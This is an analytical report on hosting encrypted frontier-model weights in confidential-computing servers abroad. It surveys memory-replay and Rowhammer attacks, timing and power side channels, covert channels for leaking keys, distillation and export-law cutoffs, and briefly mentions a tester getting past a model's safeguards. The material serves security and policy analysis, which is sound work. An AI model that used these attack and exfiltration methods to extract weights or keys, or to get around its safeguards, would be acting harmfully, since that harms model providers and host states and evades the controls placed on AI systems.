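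Better memory encryption would address the cause. Intel's older desktop version of SGX protected against replayed data but covered only 512 MB of memory. Server versions cover up to 1 TB, and Intel gave up that protection to reach this size. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead method in which the processor and some of the chips on the memory module share a counter and use it to encrypt the short codes that authenticate each piece of data, so that an old value would fail its check. The paper reports a negligible slowdown, but both the processors and the memory modules would have to change, so the method would not protect servers already installed.

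Software can provide part of the benefit now. A reader under Schneier's post quotes a suggestion to store a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of secret data, so that the ciphertext stops repeating. This doubles the space the data takes up, which would be practical for a few keys but not for everything in the CVM. The provider also couldn't apply it to Intel's own signing program, from which the attestation key leaked. It wouldn't stop DDRop either, because old data would still decrypt.

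Combining a list of approved processors with a permanent guard is the only one of these measures available today that would seriously hinder a determined state. It relies on the guard, rather than the chips, for much of the secrecy.

### The GPU's own memory

Attacks on GPU memory have also advanced, though under different conditions from the example server's. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring cells it isn't allowed to access. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which uses Rowhammer to corrupt the GPU's page tables, the records of where each program's data is. The attacker could then read and change anything in the GPU's memory. By exploiting another flaw, in NVIDIA's driver, they could take over the whole computer in under 20 seconds.

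GPUBreach demonstrated its full attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, outside CC mode. The B200 uses HBM (high-bandwidth memory), so the result may not carry over. More importantly, the attacker in GPUBreach runs a program on the victim's GPU. On the example server, all eight GPUs belong to the provider's CVM, and the host can't run anything on them unless the approved software has a vulnerability. GPUBreach would become relevant if the provider let local developers run their own code beside the model.

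In related work by other teams, GeForge forges page tables by hammering GDDR memory, and *PAGE404* (2026) breaks isolation on GPUs through the hardware that moves memory pages. Neither demonstrates an attack on a Blackwell GPU in CC mode.

A host with a laboratory could instead try to connect directly to the memory inside the GPU package, where the weights are in plaintext. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that hardware probing could recover weights from GPU memory even in CC mode. The paper doesn't demonstrate this, and the physical attack it cites as evidence recorded unencrypted traffic on the PCIe link, which CC mode encrypts. A state laboratory that succeeded would have good reason to keep the method secret, so public sources can't establish whether anyone has done it. A provider should assume that the attack is possible but expensive.

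CloakLM is meant to make a copied memory image harder to use. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so the layers are easy to recognise. CloakLM shuffles the weights and scatters them across physical memory, and Jain and colleagues report near-normal speed on Llama and Qwen models. They say they aim to make the attacker's work harder, not to keep the weights secret, and they exclude an attacker who can read the tables that map the scattered pages. GPUBreach corrupts such tables in the GPU's memory, so someone who copied all of that memory would probably get some of them too.

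### Timing, power and traffic

The host can also learn things by watching the server work. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a program on one GPU can detect what a language model on another GPU is doing. Both GPUs use the same main memory, and the spying program's reads slow down when the model is writing there. These delays were enough to estimate the length of each answer with a correlation of 0.99. For models that refuse requests briefly, they were also enough to tell a refusal from an answer with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on answers).

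The attack failed on about a third of new runs, and it depends on steady traffic from the GPU to main memory. Production-style serving software, which sends traffic in short bursts, stayed below the level at which anything leaked. The example server keeps its weights and most of its conversation caches on the GPUs, so it should leak less than the models in these tests. The tests also separated users by process, container or account, not by CVM.

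None of this exposes weights. But Song and colleagues also used the same delays to send messages between two cooperating programs, at 20 bits per second. At that rate, sending out 400 GB would take about 5,000 years, but sending a 256-bit data key would take 13 seconds. If the provider encrypted each gigabyte with a separate key, sending all 400 keys would take 85 minutes. The host would first need a hostile program inside the CVM, so protection depends on carefully reviewing the approved software, including every library it uses.

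Power consumption can also reveal keys. Researchers extracted bytes of an AES key from SEV-SNP machines through a built-in power meter. AMD pointed out in response that SEV-SNP has an option to block the hypervisor from reading the meter. That might satisfy a cloud customer, but a host state could attach its own instruments to the server's power supply, although their readings would be coarser.

The host can see memory accesses on Intel machines as well. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a researcher's framework that lets the host trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, down to a single cache line, the smallest unit the processor moves in and out of its cache. Asked whether its own products were affected, AMD replied that the techniques were already known and outside its threat model. It advises developers to write programs whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets.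 The provider's decryption program should follow that advice, although TEE.fail recovered keys from code written to run in constant time.

Even with encrypted traffic, a host watching the PCIe link could count and time the text-generation steps, because each step ends with a small copy from the GPU. With many users at once, each step would combine parts of several users' answers. Most of what the host learned would be about its own citizens, which ought to concern them more than the provider. The host would also learn the model's speed and perhaps its rough size.

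### Training a copy on the model's answers

A host can also imitate the model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model to reproduce the answers. Encryption and attestation don't hinder this, because the host state is entitled to receive the answers.

Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability in a particular area. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared mainly with its R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored only 47.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the distilled model scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%, a wider gap than in mathematics.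 These models are now old, but they show that a much smaller model can come close to the original where the training examples are concentrated and lag further behind elsewhere.

DeepSeek's examples included R1's written reasoning. A provider could have its approved program return only final answers, which would give the host less to train on. The host would also need a capable starting model and the computing power to train it. The result would be a different and probably weaker model, but no provider or key broker could switch it off.

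The arrangement makes distillation harder to detect than on an ordinary internet service. A provider that runs its own service can look for accounts sending unusually large or systematic sets of questions, but the CVM can hide the host's prompts from the provider.

Limiting the number of answers wouldn't help much either. If DeepSeek's examples had averaged 4,000 tokens each, they would have totaled 3.2 billion tokens. Asad and Grunseid measured 5,717 tokens per second on a server with eight B200s in CC mode. At that speed, one server would take about six and a half days to generate that many tokens, and a national service of 1,000 such servers running at full load would take less than ten minutes.

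## What chipmakers and their governments control

NVIDIA, Intel, AMD and the US government, whose laws bind all three companies, can withhold things the example server will need later, in some cases as soon as it next restarts. No public evidence shows that the companies can remotely switch off a model already running on the server.

### Where a vendor or government can intervene

The effects in this table apply to a server that attests only at start-up and is located in a host state that has stored all the data it can.

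| Point of control | What a vendor or government could do | Effect on the running model |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Refuse to sell or license more servers | Ages: it keeps running, but the service can't grow |
| Repairs | Refuse replacement parts | Ages until a necessary part breaks |
| Firmware signing | Withhold signed security fixes | Ages as researchers find new flaws |
| Device certificates | Issue none for new chips or updated processor firmware | Ages, since existing certificates still work |
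| Reference measurements | Stop supplying the lists of permitted hashes | Ages until the stored lists expire, then fails at the next restart |
| Revocation | Revoke a certificate, or stop confirming that certificates are good | Fails at the next restart |
| Online verifier | Close the customer's account | Fails at the next restart, unless a local verifier can replace it |
| Key broker | Order the provider or the broker to withhold the key | Fails at the next restart |

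None of these measures stops the model immediately. The provider's own program could do that, for instance by obeying a stop message, and so could a hidden function in the chips. If the server runs on a lease and the broker checks the hardware at every renewal, the last three measures take effect when the lease ends, even without a restart.

As the hardware ages, a single broken GPU would also block the next key release, because the sample release policy required eight B200s whose identifying numbers appear on a shipping list. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, all eight have a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of surviving one year and a 29% chance of surviving three. The weights fit on three GPUs, so a policy that accepted fewer than eight would postpone the problem by years.

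If researchers published a new attack and NVIDIA or Intel withheld the fix from the host state, the provider could also refuse to release the key and truthfully say that the server was unsafe.

### Cutoff, spying and forged attestation

A host state faces three separate risks from the vendors and their government. They could end its use of the model, they could use hidden functions in the chips to spy on its users, and someone with a vendor's signing keys could forge attestation reports.

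Before relying on the server, an organization can rehearse a cutoff. Its engineers can block every connection to NVIDIA, Intel and the provider, restart the machine and check whether the model runs again. They can repeat the test with the verifier's clock set past the expiry dates of the stored certificates. This should expose the dependencies that matter at start-up. It won't reveal a cutoff date or secret command in closed firmware that the test doesn't trigger, or show whether a government will order a cutoff.

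Spying is partly testable because the data has to leave through a network that the host controls. The host can record outgoing traffic and block any connection it doesn't recognise. This limits how much can leak, but the host can't be sure that nothing does, because the server may need an encrypted connection to the key broker every day. If a hidden function could choose 100 bytes of each daily message, it could send out about 36 kilobytes a year. That is only roughly a dozen pages of text, but it is enough for more than a thousand 256-bit encryption keys.

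Looking for the hidden function itself is harder. Gu and colleagues, for example, couldn't explain the 1,042 control registers that a host can still read on the H100. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, reported in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that none of the AMD, Arm or Intel processor platforms had been independently evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for testing security products. ANSSI added that the scheme had no profile for this kind of remote execution.

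Whoever controls a vendor's root key can give a false attestation report valid signatures, so checking the report itself can't reveal the forgery. According to ANSSI, confidential computing explicitly doesn't address attacks by manufacturers, their suppliers or anyone powerful enough to coerce them.

A forged attestation report would usually harm the provider, as would an attack with a key stolen through TEE.fail. A US developer has little reason to fear that its own government would forge a report, because the government could approach the company directly. A French or Korean developer has more reason to worry, since an American agency that could compel Intel might obtain the key to the model without physical access to the host's server.

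The danger for the host state is that a false report hides a changed program inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM). Unlike a distant provider, the host can check the starting image, because its own hypervisor copies the image into memory and its engineers can compute the hash. They would still have to trust the chip to run that image faithfully, and they couldn't inspect any software that the CVM later fetched in encrypted form.

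### The H20 dispute and chip location checks

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged hidden functions in the H20, a GPU it had designed to meet US limits on sales to China. Washington had agreed about two weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator said publicly that American experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in NVIDIA's chips, and it demanded an explanation with supporting documents. It published no technical evidence.

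NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a secret control would be a vulnerability that criminals and hostile states could find. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

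Both parties had an interest in the outcome, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips and NVIDIA wants to sell abroad. NVIDIA's commercial argument has some force, because the company could lose most of its foreign customers if even one kill switch were discovered. But a state that has to plan for a secret government order can't rely much on NVIDIA's incentives. The absence of a kill switch also wouldn't guarantee a host state's safety, since most of the measures in the table require only a refusal to sign or answer something.

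The regulator's complaint drew on proposals in Washington. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, starting 180 days after enactment. Exporters would have to report chips that had been moved elsewhere or tampered with. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. Supporters want to catch smuggling, which inspectors struggle to detect once a chip has left the country.

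One method measures the delay of a reply. A computer at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip can be at most

d = 200 × t / 2 kilometres

away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. The host can add delay and make the chip look farther away, but it can't make a distant chip look near unless it has extracted the signing key.

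A government could turn a location check into a shutdown function, even if the check was built without one. It could make a good location report a condition of the chip's certificate, so that a server whose host blocked the check would fail at its next restart. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built location software using its GPUs' confidential-computing features. NVIDIA said the software was optional and installed by customers themselves, and repeated that its GPUs have no kill switch.

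### Encrypted files and keys in US export law

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, enforces them. They treat an encrypted file leniently. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, in its version of January 2025, sending or storing technology or software abroad does not count as an export if it meets four conditions:

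1. The material is unclassified.
2. End-to-end encryption protects it.
3. The encryption meets the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, or is at least as effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

The provider could ship 400 GB of encrypted weights to most countries on these terms. However, the definition of end-to-end encryption requires that no third party receive the means of decryption, and a key broker run by an independent organisation would hold them. The provider could meet the definition by acting as both sender and recipient, which the section allows, but it would then also have to run the broker. The host state would be asking for independent control of the key, while the export exception is easier to meet if the provider keeps it.

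Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information*, anyone who would need permission to transfer technology or software also needs permission to hand over the key if they know that doing so will lead to an unauthorised release. The Bureau also requires permission for any use of a key that causes a release, to the same extent as for an export.

These sections don't settle whether a CVM "releases" the weights. If the hardware works, no foreign person sees the weights, and a provider could argue that sending the key to an attested machine reveals nothing. But the regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable. After TEE.fail and DDRop, a provider that sent a key to servers held by a capable and unfriendly state would find it harder to say that it foresaw no release. A November 2026 rule amended the part of the regulations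 that contains both sections, so their current wording may differ from the versions used here.

### Whether the control list covers closed weights

Whether sending a key requires permission depends on whether the weights themselves need a licence. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put weights on the US export control list for the first time. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those whose weights anyone could download.

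In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. As a legal decision that drew on Commerce's own explanation, it is more reliable than two other accounts that say the rule was rescinded. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

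The repeal came with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Since then, the control list has had no entry for closed weights. For most destinations, a provider presumably needs no licence to send the weights, encrypted or not, or the decryption key.

Commerce can end this freedom by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular item, without first publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, often before it introduced broader public restrictions. If a letter named the example model, the provider would need a licence for the next copy of the weights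 and, under the section on keys, probably for the next key release too.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026. It ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Rozenshtein recounts, Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

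On 26 June, Commerce allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes them as major US firms and government agencies. General access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Commerce had still not told Anthropic why it had imposed the controls.

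The government gave a public justification through David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export law only after it refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow flaw exposing a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

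The order's speed and reach matter more to a foreign government than the dispute over the flaw. The order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented, though the type of letter was familiar.

The order's effect on the example server would have depended on how the broker released keys. The withdrawal lasted 19 days. With a seven-day lease renewed daily, the model would have stopped on 18 or 19 June and stayed off for about 12 days. If the broker released keys only at restart, and the server restarted at random once every 60 days on average, the server would have had a 73% chance (e^(−19/60)) of running through the whole withdrawal. A server that could open a sealed key without the broker would not have needed a new key. A host state that used the model over the internet lost access the same evening.

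According to a Harvard Law Review essay, using a hosted model is probably not an export, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. The Commerce Department might reply that users can distil a model from its answers. The essay points out that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreign national the finished program in the United States as an export. At least one company has sued over the June order.

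The weights are a much easier target for the government. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A host state with encrypted weights on its territory is physically harder to cut off than an internet customer, but the provider would have a weaker legal case against an order to stop helping it. This legal difference may not last. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled US technology.

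The US government continued to influence releases after the models came back. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of another export order makes such requests hard to refuse. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The President's executive order of 2 June disclaims any licensing requirement, but the administration hasn't published the framework that followed it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including whether that framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Until that is clear, a US provider can't be sure it is free to offer this arrangement.

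The June order also worked against the government's own export policy. Companies in its AI export programme get faster licence reviews, access to federal credit and diplomatic help with foreign buyers. A technology industry source told Axios that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). According to an essay in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That trend began long before June and owes a good deal to price, but it shows that buyers who want to avoid a cutoff have alternatives.

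### American chip rules and China's draft controls

The rule that repealed the control on weights also tightened the control on chips. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert them. The Secretary of Commerce may add other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the requirement also covers related software and technology, so it could apply to some updates for servers already in place. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

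Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the required reporting takes place. A data centre in Malaysia owned by an American cloud company could therefore receive B200s without a licence, but one owned by the Malaysian government could not. The exemption doesn't help a host state that wants to own the servers so that nobody can take them away.

The government argues that Chinese companies could otherwise rent abroad the computing power they can't import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips, and affirms that the United States wants other countries to adopt its technology for legitimate purposes. That is a reasonable aim, and many host states would not be its target, but they still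 have to plan for how quickly the policy changes. In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had moved some chips bound for China itself from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 list 23 AI technologies. They cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already made public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

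| | United States, December 2026 | China, October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a closed model's weights abroad | No entry on the control list, but Commerce can require a licence by letter | Covered if the model is restricted |
| Foreign use over the internet | Commerce stopped it for two models in June, on disputed authority | Not covered |
| Openly published weights | No entry on the control list | Exempt |

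Beijing's draft would let a Chinese developer serve a restricted model to foreign users from China. To use the arrangement considered here, placing the weights in a protected server abroad, the developer would first have to comply with the export controls.

A host state that chose a Chinese provider would still need the US government's goodwill as well as China's, because the protected GPUs come from NVIDIA. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the November rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power "to or for" companies headquartered in China. The rule might cover a national service that runs a Chinese developer's model inside that developer's own CVM, depending on whom the computing is legally for.

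### The French and Swiss agencies' assessments

In its published position, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recommends switching on confidential computing where it is available, as an extra layer of defence. But ANSSI does not consider the technology secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who distrust a cloud company to choose another one or use their own hardware.

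Under that advice, a provider of shared weights should not send them to a host it considers hostile. The host state is better placed because it already runs its own hardware, but the manufacturer could still attack it. ANSSI says anyone handling highly sensitive data must consider whether to trust the whole hardware and software supply chain.

The agency also denies that confidential computing satisfies section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud services. That section protects customers from laws outside the European Union, partly by limiting foreign ownership of the cloud company. An American cloud company can't meet it by encrypting memory so that its staff can't read it. The reasoning also applies to model access, because a foreign government that can't read a server's data can still order the company running the server to shut it down.

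Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, describes confidential computing as simpler and more widely applicable than the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). It cautions that a TPM's assurance lasts only until the machine loads unknown software, which will inevitably happen, so the effort may outweigh the benefit. A provider can reduce that problem on a dedicated server by approving every program in advance, but the host state would then need the provider's approval for each change.

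ANSSI advises customers who don't trust the cloud company to get keys from a separate organisation or run the key service themselves. But a failure at the cloud company, at the key service, or in the connection between them would then stop the whole system.

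## Designs meant to keep access running after a political break

To restart the example server after a political break, the host state must either manage without the provider, the vendors and their governments, or find others to take over their roles. Each available measure removes one dependency but leaves another.

| Measure | Dependency it removes | Dependency it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stored certificates and a local verifier | The vendors' online services | Expiry dates in the stored data |
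| Permanent key release | The key broker | The processor that sealed the key |
| Spare hardware | New purchases, for some years | Security fixes from the vendors |
| Several states as key holders | Any single key holder | Holders that refuse together, and the vendors |
| Servers in a third country | The provider's need to trust the host state with the machines | The third country and the connection to it |
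| Chips from several countries | A single vendor or government | The weakest chip the broker accepts |
| Open roots of trust | A secret chip design | The factory, and whoever signs the certificates |

### Restarting on stored evidence

An offline restart needs the same certificates and revocation data as an online one, so the operator has to collect them beforehand. *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, a guide from the confidential-computing company Anjuna, gives the steps for an AMD processor. The offline machine writes a description of the certificates it needs. A connected computer fetches them from AMD, and the operator carries them back and installs them. The machine then sends them with each attestation report, so the verifier doesn't have to fetch them from AMD.

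The list of revoked certificates needs more upkeep. Anjuna's verifier rejects a list that lacks AMD's signature, is older than the one it already has, or has passed its expiry date. Without a current list, every attestation fails. By default the verifier also discards a list after 24 hours, but an operator can turn that limit off and rely on AMD's expiry date alone. Anjuna mentions an emergency override that suspends revocation checks. The host state would want that override after a break, but a provider worried about stolen attestation keys would not want the host to have it.

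For the GPUs, the operator could use Trust Outpost, NVIDIA's on-premises store of manifests and revocation data. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, subscribers get both a ready-made container and the source code, which a government's engineers could study. But the licence allows commercial use only for a paid term, lets NVIDIA audit the customer's usage records, and requires customers who pass cached results to their own users to notify those users promptly of revocations. A state could ignore an expired licence, but a private company running the servers for it would be in breach of contract.

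The certificate used to sign a stored revocation answer can also expire. NVIDIA's sample answer was valid for one day, and its signing certificate expired on 31 October 2026, so both would now be out of date at a site that had stored them.

The broker's policy could treat NVIDIA's last valid answer as current for two years once NVIDIA has stopped replying and several outside parties have declared a political break. The declaration is necessary because the host could otherwise trigger this rule by unplugging a cable. But the broker would then receive no new revocations. If someone extracted a processor's attestation key a month later, the stored list would still show that processor as good.

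### Permanent keys and spare machines

A longer lease delays the broker's next decision about access, while sealing the key to a server's processor makes that decision unnecessary. However, only the processor that sealed the key can unseal it, so a state that wants spare servers must have a key released to each one while relations are still good. The release policy must also list the spare GPUs by number.

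The number of spare GPUs needed is modest. At the 5% yearly failure rate assumed earlier, the chance that at least eight are still working after three years depends on how many the state started with:

| GPUs at the start | Chance that eight still work after three years |
|---|---|
| 8 | 29% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 12 | 98% |

This assumes that spares in storage fail as often as GPUs in use, which is probably pessimistic. It leaves out the processors, memory modules and power supplies, which would need spares of their own.

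Each spare server with a sealed key adds to the provider's risk because the host could attack it in a laboratory. Spares also don't keep software up to date. If NVIDIA withheld its updates, twelve GPUs bought in 2026 would still be running 2026 firmware in 2029.

### Five states as key holders

Several states could each hold part of the key, instead of one broker holding all of it. NVIDIA already separates the role of key-release authority from those of the model provider and the site operator, so a group of states could take on that role without changing the rest of the system. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its hardware doesn't stop. Splitting the key helps with this threat, because one corrupt administrator would have only a share that is useless on its own.

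The standard method is Shamir's secret sharing. To let any three of five holders recover a key k, the provider picks two random numbers, a and b, and forms

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The holders receive f(1), f(2), f(3), f(4) and f(5). Three points determine the curve, so any three holders can work out k, which is f(0). With only two points, a curve exists for every possible value of k, so two holders learn nothing about it.

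The CVM should combine the shares, because any holder who did so would have the key. Each holder would check the server's attestation, encrypt its share with the CVM's public key and send it. This protects the key from one dishonest holder, but not from a forged attestation report, because all five would check the same evidence and a report signed with a stolen Intel key would fool them all.

Suppose each holder cooperates with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that at least three do so is

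10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

If a vendor must also cooperate, for instance by supplying fresh revocation data, and does so with probability 0.7, the figure falls to 0.942 × 0.7 = 0.66. Adding a sixth holder, with three shares still enough, would raise it only to 0.69, and adding more could never raise it above 0.7. Storing enough evidence to work without the vendor would restore it to 0.942.

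The number of shares required also affects secrecy, because enough holders acting together could rebuild the key outside any protected machine. If each share has a 5% chance of leaking, again independently, the trade-off is:

| Shares required | Chance of release | Chance that enough shares leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
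| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three of five shares looks like a sensible compromise only if the holders decide independently. If three of them are close allies that always act together, the alliance alone decides whether release succeeds, because the other two holders can't supply three shares. The probability of release then falls from 0.942 to 0.8. Even an alliance of two lowers it to 0.896.

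A shared crisis reduces the chance of release more than these averages suggest. Suppose each holder cooperates with probability 0.9 in ordinary times and 0.3 in a crisis, and one release in six is attempted during a crisis. Each holder's average is still 0.8, but release succeeds 99% of the time in ordinary periods and 16% of the time in a crisis, or 85% overall. The host state should plan with the 16% figure because it wants the guarantee for a crisis.

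These probabilities are all invented, and nobody has the data to estimate real ones. They do show that the holders should be states with different alliances and trade dependencies and, if possible, different reasons for wanting the arrangement to last.

### Servers in a third country

The servers could instead be in a third country that the provider and the user state both trust more than they trust each other. This helps the provider most, because the state with the strongest motive to copy the weights would no longer have the machines. Placing the servers there would also make a list of approved processors more useful. Chuang and colleagues intend such lists for processors known to be in physically secure places, and a guarded data centre in the third country could be such a place.

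The user state would exchange one foreign dependency for another. The third country could switch off the servers or give in to pressure from the provider's government, and someone could cut the connection to it. If two host countries each had an independent 0.8 probability of continuing to serve, the probability that at least one would do so would be 0.96. But the state would have to pay for two sets of servers, and both sets would still need the same vendors.

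Confidentiality would be weaker for the user state too. Its officials' prompts would pass through machines in a third country, which might recover the keys that protect them if it were willing to fit a memory interposer. Distance would add little delay. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a server 5,000 km away adds about 50 milliseconds to each exchange, which a person waiting for a paragraph of text would hardly notice.

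The US chip rule of November 2026 also narrows the choice of neutral host, since Brazil, Singapore and the other three countries it names might otherwise be plausible. Using the rule's exemption for companies with US headquarters would bring back the dependency the user state was trying to escape.

### Confidential computing on AMD and Chinese chips

AMD now offers an alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs, at least according to its own documentation. It launched the MI400 series in July (AMD, 2026). AMD's white paper on the design states that the MI455X supports a trusted execution environment with Trusted I/O, AMD's version of direct access between a CVM and a device. The GPU has its own root of trust and uses SPDM, the standard NVIDIA also uses to authenticate its GPUs. Optional AES-256-GCM encryption protects the links between GPUs, and one virtual machine's protected domain can span several GPUs.

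Each MI455X has 432 GB of memory, so one could just hold the example model, with 32 GB left for conversation caches, though two would be more practical. AMD also plans to release the MI430X, a related chip aimed at government AI projects, in 2027. All this information comes from AMD, and outsiders have had little time to test it. When Gu and colleagues examined NVIDIA's protections, they found them less tidy than NVIDIA's white papers had suggested. AMD is also an American company, so a host state using its GPUs would no longer depend on NVIDIA but would still depend on the US government.

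Chinese companies have built several of the necessary parts. Hygon says its processors and AI accelerators both support confidential computing, according to *HaiGuang Information releases the annual version of DCU software stack* (GMT8 Press, 2026). On a developer site for Huawei's Kunpeng processors, *在机密虚机中使用GPU搭配vLLM推理框架部署Llama2大模型* (张, 2025) explains how to run the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a GPU from inside a Kunpeng confidential virtual machine. A setup guide for a small model does not show that the combination would withstand a hostile state.

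The most detailed Chinese design is *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a research prototype from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich. The researchers modified the firmware of an Ascend 910A accelerator so that it could protect a model without a protected central processor, and found little loss of speed. This is an advantage for shared weights because TEE.fail and DDRop both attack the processor's memory, which shouldn't contain readable weights in this design. The weights' owner must trust the accelerator's maker instead. The 910A is also an old chip. Epoch AI, a research institute, names the Ascend 950 as Huawei's flagship for 2026, and results from a modified 910A can't establish what the 950 protects.

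Chinese cloud companies have relied on American parts for confidential computing. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a secure LLM inference environment on a heterogeneous confidential computing instance*, last updated in September 2025, describes servers that use Intel's TDX. Setup includes installing NVIDIA's driver, and some of the servers have eight GPUs.

### What mixed hardware does to security

Whether a second supplier helps depends on whether the broker accepts either supplier's hardware or requires both. Suppose each vendor cooperates with probability 0.7, and each platform has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the host can exploit. If all these events are independent:

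| Release policy | Chance that the vendors allow a restart | Chance that the host gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two platforms | 91% | 19% |
| Both platforms together | 49% | 1% at best |

Accepting either platform improves access but weakens secrecy, because the host can choose to attack the weaker one and get the same weights. The provider also has to adapt, review and approve the inference program for each platform.

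Requiring both does the reverse. The 1% is also hard to achieve, because it applies only to the decision to release the key. Even if two security chips from rival countries both had to approve a server before it received anything, some GPU would then have to hold the readable weights, and a host that could open that GPU's package could get them without involving the other country's chip.

The events are not really independent either. The TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD machines, and a single US government order could reach NVIDIA, Intel and AMD on the same day. For keeping access, the useful second supplier is one outside US jurisdiction. But a US provider would probably be least willing to send its key to that supplier's hardware, because the supplier's government might be able to force it to forge an attestation report.

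### Open hardware and the closest published proposal

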